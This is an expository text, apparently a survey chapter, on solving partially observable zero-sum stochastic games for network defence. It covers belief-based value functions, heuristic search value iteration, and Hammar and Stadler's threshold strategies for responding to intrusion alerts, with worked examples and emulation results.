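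$$V(\mu) = \max_{\pi_D} \min_{\pi_A} \Big[ \sum_{s,a,b} \mu(s)\, \pi_D(a)\, \pi_A(b \mid s)\, r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{a,o} \pi_D(a)\, \Pr(o \mid \mu, a, \pi_A)\, V(\mu^{a,o}) \Big].$$

Here $\mu^{a,o}$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action $a$ and signal $o$, and $\Pr(o \mid \mu,a,\pi_A)$ is the denominator of that rule. The equation has the same form as Shapley's, with the next belief in place of the next state. Like Shapley's, it is a contraction, so it has exactly one solution, and applying it repeatedly converges to that solution.

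The defender's next belief, unlike the next state, depends on the attacker's whole strategy, because the same alert is more likely to indicate an attack when attacks are frequent. The attacker therefore also has to choose how much the defender will learn.

### The shape of the value with two states

In a simple example, a server is either clean or compromised, and the game has two steps and a discount factor of 0.9. In the first step the defender only watches. An attacker who holds the server can steal data or lie low. If the attacker steals data, the defender loses 2, and an alert goes off with probability 0.8. If there is no theft, a false alarm occurs with probability 0.1. In the second step the defender either rebuilds the server and loses 5, or leaves it alone and loses 10 if it is compromised.

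Let $p$ be the defender's initial belief that the server is compromised. Four strategies are enough to play optimally from any $p$:

| Defender's strategy | Loss if clean | Loss if compromised | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rebuild | 0 | 11 | below 0.11 |
| Rebuild after an alert with probability 0.63 | 0.29 | 8.71 | 0.11 to 0.50 |
| Always rebuild after an alert, otherwise with probability 0.37 | 1.93 | 7.07 | 0.50 to 0.82 |
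| Always rebuild | 4.50 | 6.50 | above 0.82 |

The defender's payoff from each strategy is a straight line when plotted against $p$. "Never rebuild" falls from 0 to −11, while "always rebuild" falls only from −4.5 to −6.5. The value of the game at each $p$ is given by the highest of the four lines, so it falls steeply at first and flattens as $p$ rises. Such a curve is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points never passes below it.

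The same reasoning works for any number of states. For a fixed defender strategy, the attacker, who knows the initial state, can choose a best response separately for each state $s$, which leaves the defender with an expected payoff $\alpha(s)$. The strategy's expected payoff under the belief $\mu$ is $\sum_s \mu(s)\,\alpha(s)$, which is linear in $\mu$. The defender picks the best strategy for the current belief, so the value of the game is the maximum of these linear functions, which is convex. If the defender minimised losses instead, the minimum loss would be concave.

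*Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Horák and Bošanský, 2016) shows that a finite number of lines is enough for games in which pursuers hunt a hidden evader over a finite number of steps. The lines may have to represent mixed strategies. In one of the paper's examples, an evader who sees the pursuer's move before choosing its own can escape forever, but if both move at once and the pursuer chooses among three places with equal probability, the pursuer captures the evader in the first round with probability 1/3.

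Convexity also means that information never increases the defender's expected loss. In the server game, that loss is 3.66 at $p = 0.4$. If the defender learned the true state at the start, it would fall to $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 6.5 = 2.60$, so a perfect inspection would be worth up to 1.06 to the defender.

The solution shows why the attacker benefits from stealth. At $p = 0.4$, an attacker who holds the server steals with probability only 1/14. At that rate, an alert raises the defender's belief to exactly 0.5, where rebuilding is no better than leaving the server alone. Stealing more often would bring in more data now, but the defender would then do better to rebuild after every alert.

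### Solving one step at one belief

The value equation contains a maximum and a minimum over mixed strategies, and a belief that depends on one of those strategies. It reduces to a *linear program*, a problem of minimising a linear formula under linear constraints, for which fast algorithms exist. The reduction requires approximating $V$ with a set $\Gamma$ of straight lines, each with a payoff $\alpha(s)$ for every state $s$.

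The variables describe the attacker's strategy. Let $x(s,b) = \mu(s)\,\pi_A(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the state is $s$ and the attacker plays $b$. The program minimises a number $v$ subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
v &\ge \sum_{s,b} x(s,b)\, r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_o w_{a,o} && \text{for every } a,\\
w_{a,o} &\ge \sum_{s'} \alpha(s') \sum_{s,b} x(s,b)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, Z(o \mid s',a,b) && \text{for every } a, o \text{ and line } \alpha,\\
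\sum_b x(s,b) &= \mu(s), \quad x(s,b) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint lets the defender answer with the best action, and the second lets the defender continue with the best line after each signal. The problem stays linear because the value equation multiplies the value of each next belief by the probability of the signal, which cancels the division by that probability in Bayes' rule. The variable $w_{a,o}$ represents this product.

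Full value iteration would have to repeat this at every belief, and each round can multiply the number of lines.

### Heuristic search value iteration

*Heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI) avoids most of this work by improving the approximation only at beliefs that affect the answer. Trey Smith and Reid Simmons introduced it in 2004 for POMDPs, where a single decision-maker faces random outcomes. Horák and colleagues later extended it to one-sided games.

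The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on $V$. The lower bound is the maximum, at each belief, of a set of linear functions, each giving the worst-case value of some defender strategy. It never exceeds $V$ because the defender could play any of those strategies. The upper bound is the lower edge of the shape formed by joining a set of points with straight segments, where each point pairs a belief with a number no smaller than $V$ at that belief. It never falls below $V$ because $V$ is convex, and a convex function never rises above a segment between two of its points. The lower bound starts as the value of choosing all actions with equal probability, and the upper bound starts from a game in which the defender sees the state.

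Each trial starts from the initial belief. The algorithm solves the linear program with the lower bound to get an attacker strategy, and the corresponding one with the upper bound to get a defender strategy. Each strategy is too optimistic from its own player's point of view. Under these strategies, each pair of a defender's action and a signal leads to a new belief. The algorithm moves to the new belief with the largest remaining gap between the bounds, weighted by the probability of the pair, and repeats the process there. When no next belief has too wide a gap, the algorithm works back along the path, adding a new line and a new point at each belief it visited.

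In the two-step server game with $p = 0.4$, four trials are enough. For the last step, the lower bound starts at the value of rebuilding with probability one half, and the upper bound starts at the value the defender would get if it knew the state. The gap between these starting bounds is the same after either signal, so the first trial follows the more likely signal, which is no alert.

| | Belief visited in the last step | Lower bound at 0.4 | Upper bound at 0.4 |
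|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | −4.85 | −2.60 |
| First trial, no alert | 0.13 | −3.82 | −3.00 |
| Second trial, alert | 0.84 | −3.66 | −3.23 |
| Third trial, no alert | 0.39 | −3.66 | −3.57 |
| Fourth trial, alert | 0.50 | −3.66 | −3.66 |

The first two trials assume that the attacker always steals. By the third, the lower bound is accurate enough to show that the attacker should steal only one time in 14, which changes the defender's beliefs after each signal. A defender who accepts an error of 0.1 could stop after three trials.

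The defender also needs a strategy that achieves the game's value, and choosing actions from the belief alone can fail to produce one. After an alert the belief is 0.5, and at that belief rebuilding the server and leaving it alone are equally good. A defender who solved the last step afresh might therefore never rebuild. The attacker could then steal every time, and the defender's expected loss from the start would be 4.40 instead of 3.66. The correct probability of rebuilding, 0.63, comes from the first step, because rebuilding is meant to deter theft at that step. HSVI calculates this probability from the *dual* of the linear program, a companion problem with one variable for each constraint. These variables give the defender's mix of actions now and the mix of lines to follow after each signal. A defender who keeps to that plan secures at least the lower bound against every attacker.

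### When the search stops

Discounting multiplies an error $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so the algorithm can allow a gap of nearly $\varepsilon\gamma^{-t}$ between the bounds at that depth and still keep the final error within $\varepsilon$. The allowed gap grows with depth until it exceeds any possible gap, which limits the length of a trial. If the bounds are never more than 100 apart, the target error is 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, a trial lasts at most about 90 steps, before a small correction.

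The correction is needed because the attacker can change strategy slightly and steer play to a belief that the algorithm has never visited, however close it is to one already dealt with. This cannot happen in a POMDP, where the beliefs that can follow a given belief are fixed. Horák and colleagues therefore lower the tolerance a little at each depth, so that closing the gap at one belief also closes it at every belief within a distance $R$. This works because, if all discounted totals lie between $L$ and $U$, moving the belief by a distance $d$ changes the value by at most $(U-L)d$. Only finitely many beliefs can lie at least $R$ apart from one another, so the algorithm must stop, with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ at the initial belief.

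The proof guarantees an end but not an early one, because the number of beliefs that fit a distance $R$ apart can grow exponentially with the number of states. Horák and colleagues measured running times on three kinds of game, mostly with a discount factor of 0.95 and an error of 1 on a scale of 100:

| Game | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two pursuers hunting an evader on a 3 × 3 grid | 143 states | 9 seconds |
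| The same on a 3 × 6 grid | 1,299 states | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder crossing two guarded zones, three guards | 4,656 states | under 27 minutes |
| Intruder crossing two guarded zones, two guards | 964 states | 3.5 hours |
| Patrols on random graphs, attacks last 3 steps | up to 15 locations | under 12 minutes |
| Patrols on random graphs, attacks last 4 steps | 13 locations | 60% solved within 10 hours |

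The number of states poorly predicts how long a game takes to solve. In the second pair of games, the intruder leaves traces that a guard can find, unless the intruder pauses to remove them. A game with about a fifth as many states took almost eight times as long because the defence is harder to coordinate with a single guard in the first zone. None of these games modelled a computer network, and they are small by that standard. Twelve machines that are each either clean or compromised already have 4,096 states. Later work by the same group shrinks the problem by summarising the belief.

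Discount factors close to 1 also make games harder to solve. At 0.999, the limit on trial length in the calculation above rises from 90 steps to about 4,600. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* considers undiscounted games in which the defender incurs a cost at every step until reaching a target. Its experiments on a pursuit game show that running the original HSVI with a very large discount factor is not a feasible substitute. The paper's algorithm solves versions of the game that are cut off after a limited number of steps, and uses an additional upper bound on the full game to determine when it can stop.

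### When both sides are uncertain

If the attacker also sees only signals, the argument for convexity fails at its first step, because an attacker who does not know the state cannot choose a separate best response for each state. The attacker no longer knows the defender's belief either, so the two players cannot treat that belief as a shared starting point for the rest of the game.

Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, use the *occupancy state*, which is the probability of every possible pair of player histories, given the strategies both players have followed so far. A player's history is the sequence of actions and signals that player has had. One player's history is not enough to predict what happens next, because that also depends on the opponent's history. The pair of histories is enough, but each player has to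 choose an action without knowing the opponent's half. The occupancy state determines the expected payoff of the next step and the next occupancy state, so an equation like Shapley's becomes possible.

The occupancy state is used to plan before the game begins. Neither player observes it, because neither sees the other's strategy. Planning with it causes a more severe form of the problem in the server example, as a version of matching pennies shows. Player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails, then player 2 chooses, and player 1 wins if they match. If player 1 has tossed a fair coin, every choice by player 2 is equally good, including always choosing heads. But if player 2 were certain to choose heads, player 1 would choose heads too and win every time. A solution to the rest of the game can therefore be optimal for the occupancy state and still be unsafe in the game as a whole.

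Delage and colleagues deal with this by pairing their bounds with strategies that are valid for the whole game. They prove that the value changes at a limited rate as the occupancy state changes, and use this to build the first HSVI-style algorithm for general zero-sum POSGs that can reduce the error to any chosen level in finite time. Earlier exact methods turned the game into one large linear program over all possible histories.

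The drawback of this method is the size of the occupancy state. With two actions and two signals, each player has 1,024 possible histories after five steps, which makes about a million pairs of histories. The method also needs a fixed last step. If payoffs are discounted, an endless game can be cut off with little error. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (Cunha, Castellini and colleagues, 2023) gives the necessary length as $\log_\gamma\big((1-\gamma)\varepsilon/c\big)$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed and $c$ is the largest payoff in one step. For a discount factor of 0.9, payoffs of up to 10 and an error of 1, that is 44 steps, and each player would have around $8 \times 10^{25}$ possible histories at the last decision. In a one-sided game with two states, by contrast, the belief is a single number however long the game lasts.

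A limit on the rate of change also gives little information, because knowing the value at one point bounds it nearby but the bound loosens with distance in every direction. Cunha and colleagues prove the stronger result that the value is a convex function of the occupancy state when that state is written in a suitable form. A convex function always has a line that touches it at a given point and stays below it everywhere, so one solved position gives information about distant ones. They contribute the proof, and how much it speeds up computation depends on the algorithms that use it.

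Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025) object in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* that the earlier conversions changed the game. Some let a central planner see an occupancy state that no player can see. Others assumed that both players announce their strategies, and the resulting strategies could be easy to exploit in the original game. In their version, each player tracks the set of occupancy states consistent with that player's own past strategy, whatever the opponent did. The true occupancy state is the only one that belongs to both sets. Escudie and colleagues prove that this conversion preserves values, equilibria and what each player knows. An algorithm based on it matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard test games. It still plans over histories and for a finite number of steps, so it organises the calculation better but does not stop it from growing.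 Two papers from 2026, *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* and *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs*, continue the search for practical methods.

### Limits that no algorithm can avoid

In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that some basic questions about endless POMDPs are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine in every case whether any strategy achieves more than a given payoff. Horák and colleagues note that such questions remain undecidable with discounting, and the result carries over to POSGs because a POMDP is a POSG in which the opponent has no choices to make. HSVI only finds the value to within $\varepsilon$, so its guarantee is consistent with this result. The algorithm can fail to settle whether the value is above a given payoff only when the two are too close to distinguish at that precision.

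A game with a fixed number of steps can always be solved in principle, but solving it may take very long. Chang and White (2019) summarise the known results in *Worst-Case Analysis for a Leader-follower Partially Observable Stochastic Game*. If all players share the same payoff but not the same signals, finding an optimal strategy, or one within a guaranteed error of optimal, is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and its hardest members provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. If teams compete and their members cannot pool what they see, the complexity can rise to NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$, the class obtained when the computer can also get instant answers to problems in NP. A game between one attacker and one defender with perfect memories is easier because the linear program over histories solves it, although that program grows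 exponentially with the number of steps.

Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that when both players see the state, the value per step, $(1-\gamma)V$, approaches a limit as the players become very patient ($\gamma$ approaches 1). Jean-François Mertens conjectured that the same would hold with hidden states. Bruno Ziliotto disproved this in 2016 with a seven-state game in which the players take turns, see each other's actions and receive the same signals, but do not see the state.

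A simplified calculation shows how the limit can fail. Suppose the game has two halves, and player 1 receives 0 per step in one and 1 per step in the other. The player for whom the current half is worse can try to leave, but the attempt may trap that player there forever. Waiting for favourable signals reduces this risk, but reducing it to $\alpha$ takes about $1/\alpha$ steps. With $\lambda = 1-\gamma$, waiting loses a fraction of about $\lambda/\alpha$ of the remaining value and the risk loses about $\alpha$, so the total loss is smallest when $\alpha = \sqrt\lambda$, where it is about $2\sqrt\lambda$.

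Signals, however, change a belief in jumps. Suppose player 1 can reach only the risks 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, ..., while player 2 can reach 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... When $\sqrt\lambda$ is a power of 1/4, each player's smallest possible loss is $2\sqrt\lambda$ and the game is worth about 1/2 per step. When $\sqrt\lambda$ is twice a power of 1/4, player 1's smallest possible loss is $2.5\sqrt\lambda$ while player 2's is still $2\sqrt\lambda$, and the value is about $2/(2+2.5) = 4/9$. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the value keeps moving between about 1/2 and about 4/9.

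The value still exists for any fixed discount factor, so a defender with a discount factor of 0.9 is unaffected. But in these games, a defender who knows only that an intrusion campaign will be long cannot assume that a strategy computed for 0.999 would be nearly optimal for 0.9999.

### When the defender commits first

In all of these games, the players choose their strategies without seeing each other's. In a *leader-follower* game, such as the patrol games described earlier, the defender openly commits to a strategy first. This doesn't change the value of a zero-sum game, because an optimal defence already accounts for the attacker's best response. The strategy that HSVI computes is therefore just as safe if the attacker learns it.

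Committing can help when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. In the earlier one-step game, the defender sees a signal and then decides whether to rebuild the server. In equilibrium, the defender rebuilds with probability 0.75 after an alert and loses 1.11 on average.

If the defender instead commits to rebuilding after an alert with a probability just above 0.75, the attacker no longer gains by attacking and stays away. The defender then loses only by rebuilding after false alarms. A false alarm occurs with probability 0.1 and each rebuild carries a loss of 5, so the average loss is $0.1 \times 0.75 \times 5 \approx 0.38$. Commitment cuts the loss by two thirds, although the defender behaves almost as before.

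This outcome would not last without commitment. If nobody attacks, every alert is false, and the defender would rather ignore it. The attacker would anticipate this and start attacking again. The defender therefore needs something that binds it to the plan, such as a script that rebuilds the server automatically, and the attacker must know about this commitment to be deterred.

The leader-follower POSGs that Chang and White developed from 2015 extend this idea to many steps and hidden states. The follower knows the leader's whole strategy, and each player sees its own part of the state but only noisy signals about the other's. The leader must know the follower's payoffs to predict its response. In their 2019 paper, Chang and White instead assume that the leader doesn't know what the follower wants, what it has observed, or whether it is rational. For each action it could take, the leader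 assumes the follower will respond in the way that is worst for the leader, and then chooses the action with the best worst case.

Chang and White have the leader predict a single response by the attacker from the leader's own information. This turns the game into a problem for one decision-maker, but the value may no longer be convex in the belief. In a one-sided game, the attacker's minimum is taken separately in each state, which leaves a linear function of the belief. Here the minimum is taken over the average across states. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so the linear functions that HSVI relies on no longer give valid bounds. Chang and White instead compute a lower bound on the leader's value by working backwards from the last step, and apply the method to a plant manager protecting a supply of liquid egg against a poisoner.

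Their worst case can be too mild if the predicted response ignores the hidden state. Suppose one of two servers holds valuable data, the defender considers each equally likely to hold it, and an attack on that server causes a loss of 10. The predicted response then causes an average loss of 5, but an attacker who knows where the data is inflicts the full 10. The worst case can also be too harsh, because the predicted response takes the defender's current action into account, so the defender gains nothing by acting unpredictably. In the one-step inspection game at the start, such a defender would inspect every time and lose 1, although inspecting three times in four would limit the loss to 0.75.

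## When should a defender respond to alerts that may be false?

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) works for any one-sided zero-sum game, but some games have a structure that makes their strategies easier to find and describe. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) study one such game, in which a defender watches for intrusion alerts on a company network and decides when to act on them. Some alerts are false, and a response may fail to stop a real intrusion. The game first appeared in a workshop paper by Hammar and Stadler (2022), *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, and Hammar's doctoral thesis contains a revised version of the game.

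### The rules

The game has three states: no intrusion, intrusion and ended. The attacker can act twice, once to start the intrusion and once to quit. The defender has a limited number of responses, seven in the experiments, and must use them in a fixed order, from the least to the most disruptive. The first revokes user certificates and recovers accounts that the attacker may have taken over. The second blocks internet addresses that the intrusion detection system has flagged. The next four drop traffic that triggers alerts, starting with the lowest-priority alerts. The seventh closes the gateway to all outside traffic, which shuts out customers as well as the attacker.

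Let $l$ be the number of responses the defender has left, which both players know. The players choose simultaneously at each step. The table gives the payoffs and transitions used in the experiments, where the discount factor is 0.99.

| State | Attacker | Defender | Defender's payoff | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | waits | waits | 0 | no intrusion |
| No intrusion | waits | responds | −2/*l* | no intrusion |
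| No intrusion | starts | waits | 0 | intrusion |
| No intrusion | starts | responds | −2/*l* | intrusion |
| Intrusion | stays | waits | −1 | ended with probability 1/(2*l*), otherwise intrusion |
| Intrusion | stays | responds | 20/*l* | ended with probability 1/(2*l*), otherwise intrusion |
| Intrusion | quits | either | 0 | ended |

There is one exception: the last response always ends the game. The game is zero-sum.

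The chance of stopping an intrusion at each step rises as the defender uses up responses, from 1/14 with seven left to 1/10 with five and 1/4 with two. Each response raises this chance only from the next step onwards. Hammar explains that a defence may not take full effect until the intruder reaches a certain stage. A defender with $l$ responses left earns $20/l$ for responding during an intrusion, even if the intrusion continues.

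The defender's signal $o$ is the number of alerts in the latest step, weighted by their priority. The probability of each signal, $Z(o \mid s)$, depends only on whether an intrusion is under way. The game is one-sided, meaning that only the defender has incomplete information, so the attacker knows the defender's belief.

### One episode

To follow the game through an episode, suppose that alert counts have just three levels, with these made-up probabilities:

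| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Intrusion | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A low count multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 0.375, a medium count by 2 and a high count by 8. Suppose also that the defender expects an attack to start with probability 0.1 at each step and does not expect the attacker to quit. If the defender's belief in an intrusion is $\mu$ and the game continues, the belief before the next alerts arrive is

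$$\mu^- = \frac{0.1\,(1-\mu) + \mu\,(1-\varphi_l)}{1-\mu\,\varphi_l}, \qquad \varphi_l = \frac{1}{2l}.$$

The numerator is the chance that an intrusion has just begun plus the chance that an earlier one has survived. The denominator is the chance that the game has not ended.

Let the defender respond when the belief reaches 0.30 with seven responses left, 0.45 with six and 0.60 with five. The episode might then go as follows:

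| Step | True state | Alerts | Belief | Responses left | Defender | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no intrusion | – | 0 | 7 | waits | 0 |
| 2 | no intrusion | medium | 0.18 | 7 | waits | 0 |
| 3 | no intrusion | medium | 0.41 | 7 | responds | −0.29 |
| 4 | intrusion | low | 0.23 | 6 | waits | −1 |
| 5 | intrusion | high | 0.77 | 6 | responds | 3.33 |
| 6 | intrusion | medium | 0.88 | 5 | responds | 4 |

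The defender sees two medium counts in a row and revokes certificates unnecessarily in step 3. The attacker starts the intrusion in that step, but the count in step 4 is low, so the defender doesn't notice it. The intrusion survives steps 4 and 5, with probability 11/12 each time, and the defender stops it at the end of step 6, which had a probability of 1/10. The discounted total is 5.76.

A careful attacker would have avoided this outcome. It sees the high count in step 5, knows that the defender's belief has risen to 0.77, and can quit before the response reduces its payoff. The defender's total is then −1.25, mostly from the one step in which the intrusion went unanswered. An optimal attacker never lets the value of the game rise above zero, because it can always decline to attack or quit. The payoffs of $20/l$ therefore mainly deter the attacker from prolonging an intrusion.

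### The cost of acting early and of acting late

Responding to a false alarm reduces the defender's payoff by 0.29 if it is the first of seven responses and by 2 if it is the last. Wasting all seven loses 5.19 before discounting, about as much as leaving an intrusion unanswered for five steps. If only the current step mattered, and the attacker were sure to stay, the defender would expect $(20\mu - 2(1-\mu))/l$ from responding and $-\mu$ from waiting, where $\mu$ is the probability of an intrusion and $l$ is the number of responses left. Responding is then better when $\mu$ exceeds $2/(22+l)$, which is 0.07 with seven responses left and 0.09 with one. These thresholds are low because responding to a real intrusion gains ten times what responding to a false alarm loses.

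Waiting also lets the defender see the next alerts, which may show whether a response is needed. Suppose one response is left, two steps remain, and the attacker neither starts an intrusion nor quits. Responding now is worth $22\mu - 2$. If the defender waits while an intrusion is under way, the defender loses 1, and the intrusion has an even chance of ending by itself. The defender then sees another alert count and, at the beliefs that matter here, responds unless the count is low. With the probabilities above, this plan is worth about $6.18\mu - 0.40$. The two options are equally good at a belief of 0.10, so the chance to see more alerts raises the threshold slightly. At a belief of 0.30, the defender should respond at once, because responding is worth 4.60 and waiting 1.46.

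### Why the best response is often a threshold

Hammar and Stadler's main theorem is that the defender always has a best response with one threshold for each number of responses left. With $l$ left, the defender responds exactly when $\mu \ge \alpha_l$. The thresholds satisfy $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \dots \ge \alpha_L$, so a defender with more responses left acts on weaker evidence.

The theorem assumes that a higher alert count is never weaker evidence of an intrusion. This means that the ratio $Z(o \mid 1)/Z(o \mid 0)$, where 1 stands for an intrusion and 0 for none, never falls as the alert count $o$ rises. Statisticians call this property *total positivity of order 2*. The sensor in the episode has this property because its ratios rise from 0.375 to 2 to 8. A sensor would lack it if, for example, an intruder often switched off logging, so that an unusually low count was also suspicious.

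The threshold is easiest to explain when one response is left and the attacker's plan does not depend on the defender's belief. The payoff from responding is then a straight line in $\mu$. The value of the defender's best plan is a convex curve, as in the two-step server game, and never lies below that line. Responding is optimal where the curve meets the line, which can happen only on a single interval. Responding at once is best when the defender is certain of an intrusion, so this interval includes $\mu = 1$ and runs from some threshold up to 1.

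When the defender has more responses left, the payoff from responding includes the value of the remaining ones and is no longer a straight line. The proof then needs the assumption about alerts. Under this assumption, a defender who is more suspicious now will also be more suspicious after any given alert count, and should expect higher counts. A higher belief therefore never makes responding less attractive.

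Hammar and Stadler state the result for every attacker strategy, but it fails for some strategies that depend on the defender's belief. Suppose the defender can respond only once. The attacker starts an intrusion half the time when the belief is zero, never starts one at any other belief, and quits as soon as the belief reaches 0.5. After the first step, a low count puts the belief at 0.27, and responding is worth $0.27 \times 20 - 0.73 \times 2 \approx 4$. A medium count puts the belief at 0.67. An intruder would then leave anyway, so responding gains nothing and loses 2 if the alarm is false. The defender should therefore respond at the lower belief but not at the higher one, which no threshold strategy can do.

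The theorem also gives thresholds for the attacker, who should start an intrusion only when the defender is unlikely to respond, and quit when a response is likely. In the thesis, Hammar expresses these thresholds in terms of the defender's belief. If the belief is below the defender's own threshold, the defender won't respond, so an intruder gains by staying another step. If the defender is certain of an intrusion, it will respond at every step, so the intruder should leave at once. The revised proof adds the assumption that the attacker always starts an intrusion when the belief is zero. Taken literally, this makes the game trivial, because every game begins with a belief of zero and the defender would know from the second step that an intrusion was under way.

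In equilibrium both players generally randomise, even though each has a best response that involves no randomness. If the attacker were sure to quit at a particular belief, the defender would gain nothing by responding there, but if the defender never responded there, the attacker would stay. However, Hammar and Stadler show that if the defender can always tell whether there is an intrusion, there is an equilibrium without randomness, in which the defender responds to every intrusion and the attacker never starts one.

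### Threshold Fictitious Self-Play

If threshold strategies are good enough, the defender needs to find only seven thresholds and the attacker fourteen, seven for starting and seven for quitting. Hammar and Stadler's algorithm for finding them, *Threshold Fictitious Self-Play* (T-FP), is a form of fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's past behaviour.

T-FP begins with random thresholds for both players. It then makes each threshold slightly soft, so that a small change in the threshold produces a small change in the payoff. If the threshold is $\alpha$, the defender responds with probability

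$$\left[1 + \left(\frac{\mu/(1-\mu)}{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}\right)^{-20}\right]^{-1}.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, this probability is 2 per cent at a belief of 0.45, 50 per cent at 0.5 and 98 per cent at 0.55.

T-FP next searches for a good response to the opponent's current strategy. It moves all of a player's thresholds at once, each randomly up or down by the same small amount, and simulates the game. It then simulates the game again with every move reversed. T-FP makes these moves on an unbounded scale and converts the results into thresholds between 0 and 1. The difference between the two payoffs gives a rough estimate of which way to adjust each threshold. The estimate is noisy because the difference reflects changes to all the thresholds, but it needs only two simulations however many thresholds there are. Changing the attacker's fourteen thresholds one at a time, up and down, would need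 28. In each search, T-FP adjusts the full set of thresholds 50 times.

T-FP adds the resulting thresholds to a list of all those it has found for that player, and the player's new strategy is to pick from this list at random. If the defender's list for some $l$ contains 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, then at a belief of 0.6 the defender responds about three-quarters of the time. Mixing nearly deterministic strategies in this way produces the randomness that an equilibrium needs. In the next round, each player searches for a response to the other's new strategy.

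T-FP stops when its estimate of the two strategies' *exploitability* falls below 0.2. Exploitability is the total amount the players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other kept its current strategy, so it is zero in equilibrium. Suppose the defender currently gets −1.0, could raise this to −0.8 by switching, and would fall to −1.3 if the attacker switched. The exploitability is then $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$.

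Fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games if each player finds a true best response in every round. T-FP may not find one, because its threshold search can stop at a local optimum, as Hammar notes, and because the best response may not be a threshold strategy. The measured exploitability is therefore better evidence than the convergence theorem that T-FP's strategies are close to an equilibrium. In the first version of the work, Hammar and Stadler estimated exploitability using best responses from dynamic programming, which is not restricted to threshold strategies.

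### Tests on an emulated network

Hammar and Stadler tested the strategies by emulation, running real software on virtual machines that copied a network of 31 devices, including web servers, databases and a gateway. The network used Snort, an intrusion detection system. On average, 20 simulated customers arrived in each 30-second step and used randomly chosen services. During an intrusion, the attacker ran one of 25 commands in each step: eight kinds of network scan, nine password-guessing attacks and eight exploits of known weaknesses.

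The researchers recorded alerts over 23,000 steps, or about eight days of network time, and fitted one probability distribution to the alert counts during intrusions and another to the counts at other times. The two distributions overlap heavily at low counts, but very high counts are common only during intrusions. For the thesis, Hammar refitted the distributions and checked the assumption about alerts by comparing counts in pairs. Almost all of the roughly 241 million comparisons were consistent with the assumption. The theorem requires all of them to be, so it applies only approximately to this network.

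Running T-FP for 500 rounds took about five hours on one graphics processor. The researchers trained it four times from different random starts. After each round they played 500 simulated and five emulated games, so each point on the emulation curves is based on only 20 games across the four runs. The results levelled off after about 100 rounds. Exploitability fell to small values in both simulation and emulation, and the defender's payoffs were almost the same in both. The emulated network also supplied the data for the simulator, so the close match shows that three states and two alert distributions summarise that network well. It is weaker evidence of how the strategies would perform on a real network, where the researchers did not test them for safety reasons.

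One test compared the T-FP defender with three simple rules. The first responds to any alert, and the second responds once Snort has dropped 100 packets. The third is an ideal that no real defender could follow, because it knows when the intrusion starts and then uses all seven responses in a row. As the attacker learned, the first two rules did worse and the T-FP defender did better. The attacker was learning to beat T-FP, so one trained against the first two rules might have hurt them even more. On the other hand, T-FP was trained on the same payoffs used for scoring, while the Snort rule was not.

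Intrusions lasted two steps (one minute) on average against the T-FP defender and three steps (a minute and a half) against the Snort rule. They lasted almost no time against the rule that responds to any alert, but only because that rule usually closed the gateway before an attack began. It also blocked the most customer traffic. The T-FP defender blocked slightly more customer traffic than the Snort rule but stopped more of the attacker's traffic.

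T-FP came close to equilibrium much faster than *neural fictitious self-play*, a general method that trains neural networks and does not use thresholds. The comparison with HSVI is less clear. HSVI narrowed the gap between its bounds on the value of the game to less than 5 within an hour. Hammar and Stadler take this as a sign that the two algorithms converge in similar ways, but a gap of 5 is very wide for this game. The value is at most zero, because the attacker can always stay away or quit, and at least −5.19, because a defender who responds at every step loses no more than that. With one response left, the value is between −2 and 0 by the same argument. The HSVI result therefore adds little to the bounds from these two simple strategies, whereas T-FP reached an estimated exploitability below 0.2.

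The computed value curve is lowest when the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way is about 0.25, and it rises to zero when the defender is certain. The paper plausibly explains that the attacker wants the defender to be unsure, but not so suspicious that it uses up its responses before the attack. However, the curve was computed with HSVI to within an error of 4, which is too large to establish where the lowest point lies.

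### The flow-control tests of 2026

*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) uses the same game in later experiments and calls it "flow control", because the defender's responses block or redirect network traffic. The paper presents a software platform that emulates a network, estimates a model from the data, trains strategies in simulation and tests them in the emulation. The platform includes both the game, in which the attacker chooses when to start and quit, and a simpler version, in which an intrusion starts with probability 0.01 in each step (after 50 minutes on average) and continues until the defender has used all its responses. In the simpler version, the defender sees severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts.

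Hammar compared the trained strategies with a fixed rule that blocks traffic when the belief in an intrusion exceeds 0.75. Across the platform's test problems, the trained strategies did significantly better than fixed rules, and only slightly worse in emulation than in simulation. For flow control, the trained strategies and the fixed rule both use thresholds on the belief, so the advantage must come from choosing better thresholds and adjusting them to the number of responses left, and in the game version also from randomising. A threshold of 0.75 would certainly be too high with the payoffs in the episode above, where a wasted response carries such a small penalty.

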